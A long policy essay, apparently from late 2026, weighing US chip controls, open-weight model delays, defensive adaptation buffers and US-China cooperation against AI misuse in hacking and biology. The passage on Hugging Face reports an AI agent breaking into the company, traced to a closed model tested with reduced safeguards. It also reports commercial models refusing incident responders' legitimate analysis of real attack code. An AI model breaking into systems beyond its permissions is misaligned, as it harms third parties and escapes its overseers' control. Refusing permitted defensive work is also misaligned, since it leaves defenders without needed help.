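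American law has little power to stop Chinese companies from releasing open models, because a Chinese company that puts its own model on the internet isn't exporting anything from the United States. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. The US government could also forbid American businesses to use these models. That might reduce the dependence that worries the House committees, but it would be unlikely to stop a ransomware gang, which is already breaking the law.

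Tech Policy Press opposes a ban and would instead require developers of both open-weight and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Before publishing a model, a company might have to test it for cyber and biological dangers with its safeguards removed, since a misuser would run it that way. Most models would presumably pass and stay open. For a model that failed, the requirement would amount to a ban on publication, which would raise the constitutional problem again in a narrower form. The requirement would also bind only developers whom a court could punish, so the decision to publish the best open-weight models of 2026 would still be made in China.

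## Who gains from delay, attackers or defenders?

Holding a rival back can, at best, add some months before criminals and terrorists can download a given capability. Those months may prevent harm or only postpone it, depending on what defenders do with them. Writing and installing a fix for one serious software flaw takes about two months, which is less than most of the lags measured in 2026. The main defences against a biological attack take about a year or longer.

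### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests preparing for hacking by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease surveillance. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

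The value of a buffer depends on how long the defence takes to build. Let *B* be the length of the buffer and *N* the time the defence takes. If defenders start as soon as the capability appears, attackers can use it against unprotected targets for

*N* − *B* months, or not at all if the defence is ready first.

If a defence takes ten months, a four-month lag leaves six months of exposure and an eight-month lag leaves two, so doubling the lag removes two-thirds of the exposure. A longer lag helps much more here, where the defence ends the danger, than in the earlier calculations, where the danger never ended and a longer lag prevented a shrinking share of misuse. But if the defence takes only three months, the longer lag adds nothing. And if defenders start a ten-month defence only after the first attack, they are exposed for at least ten months, however long the lag was.

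Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by making it start earlier and end later. Testers can give earlier warning by forecasting new capabilities. Companies can delay wide availability by keeping new models private for a while, as most leading companies already do. In the formula, four months of earlier warning counts as much as four months of extra lag, and it requires no export controls.

She supports limited delay of this kind but doesn't promise it will be enough. Infrastructure operators may be very hard to reform, or the buffer may be too short. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil.

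Fast progress is a problem because the same people have to build many of the defences. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, and one team needs ten months to deal with each. The team falls four months further behind every time. Extending the lag from four months to eight gives the team four extra months only once, so the backlog keeps growing.

### Withholding a model

Delay can also hold back defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a laboratory that has built a dangerous but useful model and must decide whether to publish it. If it doesn't, other people look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign equivalent.

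Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ*, so that its chance of having one by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*λt*),

and its expected wait is 1/*λ*. Publishing the model raises that chance to 1 immediately. If having the model is worth one unit of capability, publication adds e^(−*λt*) units to what the group could otherwise expect to have at time *t*. The table uses Commey's baseline rates and looks one year ahead.

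| Group | Rate per year | Expected wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What publication adds after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Indefinite | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

With these numbers, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders state agencies and well-organised gangs, who find another source sooner. Withholding it works best against opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

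Commey chose the rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The table also assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone. In Commey's own baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, which makes the first two gains nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.47.

These gains don't settle whether to publish, because a unit of capability may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's, and nobody can recall published weights. When Commey adds up such costs and benefits under baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it, with safeguards, 1.72 years later. But permanent control was best in 18 per cent of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions Commey tried. That share was 8 per cent with narrower ranges for the inputs and 32 per cent with wider ones.

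The most useful part of the model for adaptation buffers concerns the head start. Let *μ* be the rate at which a selected defender turns access into working protection, *λ* the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and *τ* the time until publication. The chance that the defender finishes before either event is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Extra months help most when the defender is already fairly quick. At Commey's baseline, the defender needs 4.8 months on average. A four-month head start succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and an eight-month one 65 per cent. For a defender who needs two years on average, the figures are only 13 and 21 per cent. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 34 per cent of the time for this slower defender, because the adversary usually finds a substitute first.

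*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) finds in a separate model that giving both sides the newest AI doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. Keeping it from both leaves each side with the previous generation. Defenders gain when only they have the better AI, so a restriction is worth more if defenders get access at the same time.

### From a laboratory to a country

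When a laboratory withholds a model, as in Commey's case, it may keep the model from most defenders as well as attackers. Restricting China's chips has the advantage of leaving American models on sale, so a bank that uses Claude to check its software loses nothing if the next Kimi model comes out late.

Some defenders do need open-weight models, however. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried refused to handle real attack code. Commey recounts that the team finished the job on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI, an American company, later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased closed models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. An emergency arrangement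 with an American developer might have served the team as well, and Commey proposes one for identified incident responders. Foreign defenders have another reason to want models they can download, because they lost access to Anthropic's best models in June.

Commey's rule for combining routes shows how much removing one of them could achieve. If an adversary has several independent ways to get a substitute, their rates add:

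*λ* = *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + *λ*₃ + …

As an invented example, suppose a rival country's open releases account for 0.50 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year, and theft, distillation and other developers' releases account for the other 0.45. If chip controls stopped the rival's releases completely, the expected wait would rise from about 1.05 years (1/0.95) to about 2.2 years (1/0.45).

But defenders download the same models. If the rival's releases also supplied 0.50 of the defenders' 0.70, losing them would raise the expected wait for a defender without access to closed models from 1.43 years to five. Opportunists would be delayed too, since they often depend entirely on open releases.

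The 2.2-year figure depends on the assumption that closing one route leaves the others unchanged. Criminals who lost a free download would have more reason to steal a model or buy access to one, and that would shorten the wait. American companies might publish less without Chinese competition, which would lengthen it. Commey also assumes that different groups find substitutes independently, but a published model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day.

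A constant rate also fits open releases badly. At 0.95 a year, an adversary would have an 8 per cent chance of finding a substitute in the first month and a 15 per cent chance of still waiting after two years. Real open-weight models have followed the frontier more regularly than that. Losing the Chinese models in late 2026 would probably have added about three months to the wait at most, compared with more than a year in the invented example.

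The advice that carries over best is to ask separately how long attackers and defenders would be delayed. Attackers who already have a capability are not delayed at all. Commey makes this point about a state with its own substitute, and it applies equally to criminals who have downloaded GLM-5.3.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far of what defenders can do with a head start. Through it, Anthropic gave organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

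Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many of them without that check. The maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

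The low number of fixes has drawn criticism. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because they help attackers until users have installed the fixes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who may never have replied. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have fixed in their own products, so the public record probably understates what the project has achieved.

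VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about whether the project was worthwhile, because its aim was to fix flaws before anyone used them. The low number could mean either that the project worked or that attackers would not have used the flaws anyway.

VulnCheck's complaint about wasted effort is more convincing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company says it now plans to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

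If all 629 fixes came after the project started, maintainers averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, four extra months of lag would allow about 360 more fixes before attackers caught up. Maintainers could make as many extra fixes within the existing lag by working twice as fast for four months, if someone paid for the help. Businesses already work faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7 used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

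A fix helps only after people install it. Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's latest breach report puts the median time for organisations to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Together, the two steps take about two months. GLM-5.3, which could also build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, came out about four months after Mythos Preview. So defenders had time to fix and patch a flaw if someone found, confirmed and reported it promptly.

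Those times presumably leave out the many flaws that nobody fixed. In 2025, the organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, down from 38 per cent the year before. A longer lag does little to help an organisation that ignores a flaw criminals are already using.

Attackers can also study a published fix to learn how to attack machines that have not installed it. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 needed at most 48 hours to turn public fixes into a working attack. An organisation that took 43 days to install a fix, the median Verizon reports, would be exposed for about six weeks. Faster installation can shorten that period, but holding China back cannot, now that anyone can download GLM-5.3. Finding more flaws could even help attackers for a while, because each fix reveals another flaw they can exploit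 on machines that have not been updated.

Estimates of how long cyber defence needs vary with the defender. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for companies that control important software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) predicts that cyber defence will take years to catch up. Both could be right, because Mozilla can update Firefox centrally, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't risk switching off.

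Defenders may have no time left to prepare against the Chinese state. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have models with comparable hacking abilities within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Chip controls could delay this only if China doesn't yet have such models.

### Preparing for a biological attack

Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the response to Mythos is a poor guide to handling biological threats. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers, but protecting people from a pathogen depends on vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of equipment. These take a long time to put in place, so governments need to start before a dangerous model exists.

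Recent experience gives a rough idea of those times.

| Defence | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening in the US | President Biden's order of October 2023 | Rule for federally funded buyers due to take effect, April 2025 | 18 months |
| National wastewater monitoring in the US | Launch in September 2020 | Public national data on covid-19, February 2022 | 17 months |
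| A covid-19 vaccine | Genome published, January 2020 | First approval in Britain, December 2020 | 11 months |
| Worldwide vaccination | Genome published, January 2020 | More than half the world's people had received a dose by the end of 2021 | Almost 2 years |

These are examples, not forecasts. Governments had unusual amounts of money and political will for covid-19, and scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for years. Before then, the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days, which would bring vaccine development within even the shortest lags in the table of open-weight models. Manufacturing and distribution would still take longer.

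The vaccine times also start at a different point, because scientists usually can't design a vaccine against a new pathogen until they know what it is, which may be after an attack. Delaying a dangerous model doesn't let them begin that work. But governments can prepare beforehand by building factories, testing general methods and developing vaccines against whole families of viruses. For some known agents, they can also store the right vaccine. The United States already holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

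A nationwide system for detecting unknown pathogens could also take years to build, although a few sites at airports and in large cities could start sooner. The American wastewater programme began by testing for a virus that scientists had already identified. Detecting an unknown pathogen requires sequencing much more of the genetic material in a sample and deciding what looks suspicious.

A few extra months could help DNA order screening more than any other defence, because the technology exists and many suppliers already use it. The remaining work, which is mostly legal, is to make screening compulsory and to cover the suppliers and benchtop DNA synthesisers that attackers could otherwise use to avoid it. But screening blocks only one route to one kind of material, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who already has a pathogen.

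The history of the American screening rule shows how a government can lose the benefit of a delay. Toner wrote in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI thought its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. An open-weight model with probably as much biological knowledge as Claude Opus 4 appeared more than a year later, in June 2026, which was about as long as the screening rule had needed. But in May 2025 President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Four more months of lag would have done little good while the rule was in doubt.

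The buffer for novel weapons may not have started yet, if Anthropic is right that its models remain below that threshold. If a defence takes 18 months to develop, starting when the first dangerous closed model appears, and open-weight models follow six months after that model, the exposure lasts 12 months. Lengthening the lag to ten months cuts the exposure to eight months, while starting the defence a year earlier removes it. In this example, early warning therefore reduces exposure more than any plausible effect of chip controls.

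### Resilience and restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should focus mainly on resilience, society's capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. But they think the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available, because public models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

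They object mainly to the further restrictions that would have to follow. To prevent a capability from ever spreading, a government would need to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology could lead to demands for the same restrictions. They ask supporters of this approach to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

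*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups the alternatives to chip controls by when they take effect. Suppose someone wants to use AI to black out a city. The government can try to deter the attempt by making punishment more likely. The grid operator can use better security to stop the attempt from succeeding. If it succeeds anyway, spare equipment and a repair plan can restore power before many people are hurt. Unlike chip controls, these measures work just as well whether the attacker used a closed American model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

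Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to history. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became mainly defensive because companies used them on their own code. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful. In the early days of the internet, teenagers took down major websites before defences improved. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now.

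An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy publication, argues that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time because Mythos offers almost anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have. This is a fair objection to the comparison with older tools, which mostly found errors. An attacker still needed skill to turn an error into a break-in, but the newest models can do that too. The objection supports a delay more than a permanent barrier, because the article's complaint is a lack of time.

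Supporters of resilience answer that it is too late for restriction, at least in hacking. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning that Uren reads as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That was in June, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. The conclusion is reasonable for the abilities those models have, but not for the ability to break into hardened networks.

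The argument is weaker in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps, all of which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins support similar measures but consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Because it is so hard to recover from a pandemic, the case for keeping the capability from attackers, even for a few months, is stronger in biology than in hacking.

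Few people on either side want only controls on AI models or only adaptation to them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, much as countries prepare for climate change while cutting emissions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, says that preparation "must reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the models themselves.

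They disagree more about where to put money and political attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert both from upgrading cyber infrastructure. This need not happen, since different officials would license chips and secure hospitals. It becomes more likely if politicians treat a longer lead over China as protection in itself and put off the slower infrastructure upgrades.

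According to Kapoor and Narayanan, their preferred policy of resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments to act, while the president can restrict a few companies with one order. This is a reason to doubt that resilience will come soon, and so to value some delay in the meantime. But they warn that a country relying on restriction alone would be badly exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Attackers would then gain the capability sooner than anyone had planned for, with few defences in place.

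## Could the rival help to restrain misuse?

As of December 2026, the best model that anyone can download comes from a Chinese company. China's government is therefore best placed to keep that model's successor from criminals and terrorists, because it could order Chinese developers not to publish the weights. The US government can only try to make the successor less capable. China has let publication continue, but in October 2026 it drafted export rules that would give it a formal way to intervene.

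### What Beijing gains and risks from open weights

An attacker can use a downloaded Chinese model against China's power grids, banks and hospitals as easily as against American ones. Chinese defenders would also lose fairly little if companies kept weights private, because the companies could still offer them the same models as hosted services.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy, doubts that fear of dissidents will turn Chinese officials against open weights. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people online in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change officials' minds, but as of August they had not.

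The benefits of openness are easier to see. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed that China was not as far behind as many people had thought. Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into businesses around the world, some of which may later buy Chinese cloud services. Start-ups use the attention from open releases to attract investors and staff. Cheap open-weight models also undercut the American companies that benefit from the chip controls. Webster also mentions the chip shortage, which gives developers a reason to let others run their models.

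Webster concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped any of the releases by legal or other means. That seems right about the general policy, though officials may not have examined each model before it came out.

China would also gain little from acting alone. If only Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, American open-weight models would catch up in about three months. China would lose its lead among open-weight developers for a brief delay that protected every other country just as much. If American companies held back too, the delay could be longer, and Chinese companies would lose fewer customers to American open-weight rivals. China could therefore reasonably refuse a limit that applied only to its own developers but accept a joint one.

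### Rules at home, and Xi's speech

China regulates AI services much more closely than it regulates the model weights its companies publish. Its main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Webster calls the regulation of such services unusually well developed, especially for political censorship and monitoring. A criminal who uses a hosted chatbot in China is fairly easy to trace, but these rules don't restrain someone in Europe who has downloaded the same model.

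On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. Some observers took Xi's remark as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risks, but Webster disagrees because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

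Earlier in July, Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts had warned that new regulation might be imminent because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier so quickly. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

### Announcement No. 48

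On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts (*Announcement No. 48 of 2026*). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, while 12 are in solar power and five in biomedicine.

*Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (CCTV News, 2026) gives the official explanation for China's proposed export controls. China would ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would require licences for the other 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It would also ban exports of certain technology for working with pathogens. The spokesperson warned that technology such as the malicious-code tools could endanger national security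 and humanity's common security if non-state actors got hold of it. American advocates of chip controls express the same fear, and China officially gives it as a reason for a control of its own.

The draft is nevertheless generous to open publication. The table shows how it would treat a large model on the restricted list.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft | Who can watch for misuse |
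|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's website, app or programming interface | Not covered | The developer |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence | The developer |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Covered | Mainly the customer |
| By downloading newly published weights | Covered, but with an automatic licence and almost immediate approval | Nobody, on private machines |
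| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered | Nobody, on private machines |

The draft is partly backwards as a defence against misuse. A foreign bank that signed a contract for a private copy could face a full licence review, while the developer could publish the same weights for anyone to download, including ransomware gangs, with almost no delay. The draft makes more sense as an attempt to control transfers of valuable technology to particular foreign companies without hurting China's open-source industry.

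Even an automatic licence would give the government new powers, because developers would have to tell officials what they were about to publish, and officials could later stop approving releases automatically. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is using the proposal to make clear that it can close off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

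The draft's effect on misuse depends largely on what counts as a banned technology, since China presumably wouldn't grant an automatic licence to export one. Many general-purpose models can write malicious code, so officials could block the most dangerous ones if they judged models by what they can do. If they counted only tools built for that purpose, almost every open-weight model would escape the ban. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) connects the draft with an obvious test case, Z.ai's flaw-finding model. The ministry's assurance that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technology suggests the narrower definition.

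The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by early December. Until one takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must state the recipient, the country and the expected price on the registration form, which suits a contract much better than a public release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement, so the temporary rule has not stopped the release of the best open-weight models.

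### Proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In the essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, four participants discuss misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In the opening essay, Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines, share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up channels for communicating in a crisis.

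The guidelines are meant to prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which misusers look for the least restricted model in either country. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and four block 95 per cent of requests for help with an attack while the fifth blocks 10 per cent. A misuser who tries them all can use the fifth, so improving the other four would not stop him. A shared minimum would fix this for hosted models. But the guidelines Chan describes cover how deployed models behave, including limits on their answers, and anyone who downloads a model can train those limits away. Without a rule on publishing model weights as well, the least restricted model will be an open-weight one.

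Information-sharing could cover suspicious prompts, patterns of behaviour and the people involved. This would help with attackers who spread their work across several companies' models, as the man in Addis Ababa did. But some attackers work for one of the governments. If Anthropic had told Beijing how it detected the hackers it linked to the Chinese state in 2025, the hackers might have learned how to avoid detection next time. Sharing is easier where neither government would want to protect the suspects, as with a terrorist group looking for a pathogen. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

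A crisis channel would be most useful when an attacker disguises the source of an attack. If a criminal gang made its attack on an American bank look like the work of the Chinese military, officials could use the channel to find out the truth before either side retaliated.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, wants to start with small steps that need little trust, such as each country separately adopting similar limits on AI answers to chemical and biological questions. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is more doubtful because laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and governments have never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

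O'Hanlon's objection applies less to a limit on publishing weights, because if Moonshot published a forbidden model, American officials could download it too. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 also showed that testing before publication is practical when a developer offers a hosted version first. It would be harder to agree on what level of ability is too dangerous, and to tell a theft of weights from a deliberate leak.

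### What the autumn talks produced

US-China talks have not got as far as any of this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the Beijing summit in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Their negotiating teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

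Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that they finished on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. But they established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

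This is a start on Chan's crisis channel, but not on common guidelines or shared information about misusers. The AI passages in the two announcements don't mention terrorists or criminals, although the protocol that officials discussed in May was meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the next round was still to come. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

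Bessent's description fits closed models best. If a company discovers that its agents have broken into another firm, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, its government can report the break-in. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, cites that attack as a reason for rules that bind both countries, since no Chinese model or laboratory was involved. But if a gang in a third country runs a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot probably won't know, so Beijing will have no warning to pass on.

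### Does denial make cooperation more likely?

Supporters of chip controls claim that a strong American lead in AI makes China willing to negotiate. The most direct evidence is still Bessent's remark to that effect in May, and he had an interest in crediting American strength. Chinese companies did buy Nvidia's chips when the US government licensed the sales, so the United States clearly has something they want.

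But China's desire for chips gives Washington bargaining power only if Washington is willing to sell them in return for something. Amodei, for example, wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls in place. Beijing then couldn't win more chips by restricting what its companies publish. The American lead might still frighten China into cooperating, but fear could equally lead it to spend more on catching up.

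Suppose the United States licensed more H200 chips for sale to China, and China in return stopped the publication of models above some level of hacking ability. Chinese developers would train better models and keep them private, so criminals and terrorists would have access to less capable models while the Chinese state would have access to more capable ones. People mainly worried about misuse by terrorists might accept that trade, but those mainly worried about the Chinese military would probably refuse.

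Critics argue that denying China technology breeds distrust, and there is ample evidence that Chinese officials resent American pressure. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of weaponising technology and trade and of stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts. In the Brookings collection, Qi wants cooperation to avoid "technological exclusion", and Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor, advises against "comprehensive technology denial regimes". But such statements also serve China's interests, since China would like the controls to end even if they did not hinder cooperation on misuse.

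The two governments' actions are more informative than their statements, though they don't settle the question. The governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after Washington tightened the chip controls. In November that year, with the controls still in force, they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Tight controls therefore didn't prevent all cooperation. The Geneva talks achieved nothing substantial, but Zheng blames different perceptions of the threat, different policies and the change of government in Washington, not the controls. The 2026 talks followed a partial relaxation of the controls in January, so easing them may have helped. But the talks also took place alongside trade negotiations and after Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in hacking, either of which might explain them better.

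The controls may also push China to build its own chip industry, which would end their value as a bargaining tool. If Huawei's output is as far behind Nvidia's as Anthropic expects, that has not happened yet. An offer to relax the controls is probably worth more to Beijing now than in ten years.

Rivalry might also reduce misuse without any agreement. The Chinese ministry defended its October proposal by pointing out that all the major economies already control exports of such technology. If Beijing came to see its best model weights as a strategic asset, as Washington sees chips, it might stop publishing them so that American companies couldn't use them. Criminals would lose access as well. American businesses that rely on Chinese models would suffer, and so would foreign defenders like the team at Hugging Face.

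### What two countries would miss

Zheng calls US-China cooperation necessary but far from enough, and compares it with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort kept nuclear weapons from terrorists because governments controlled the materials, took legal responsibility for companies and individuals on their territory, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Because AI spreads much more easily than nuclear materials, Zheng wants the two countries to agree on a few red lines, then take them to regional bodies and the United Nations.

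The most obvious gap in an agreement between China and the United States to stop publishing powerful weights is that developers in other countries could still publish theirs. Attackers would turn to the best of those models, and its developer would have a strong commercial reason to improve it for businesses that had relied on Chinese or American weights. The two governments could put pressure on that developer, since it would probably need American chips or access to the Chinese market. If it needed the chips, export controls could help to enforce the agreement as well as hold a rival back.

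An agreement also would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. China's draft excludes public models, and nobody could enforce a rule that included them. An agreement would therefore have most effect on abilities that no open-weight model yet has, such as breaking into hardened networks or helping to develop novel biological weapons. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the three to eight months measured in 2026, the two governments will have that long to reach an agreement after a closed model first shows such an ability. The same governments took four months to get from the Beijing summit to a plan for an incident channel.
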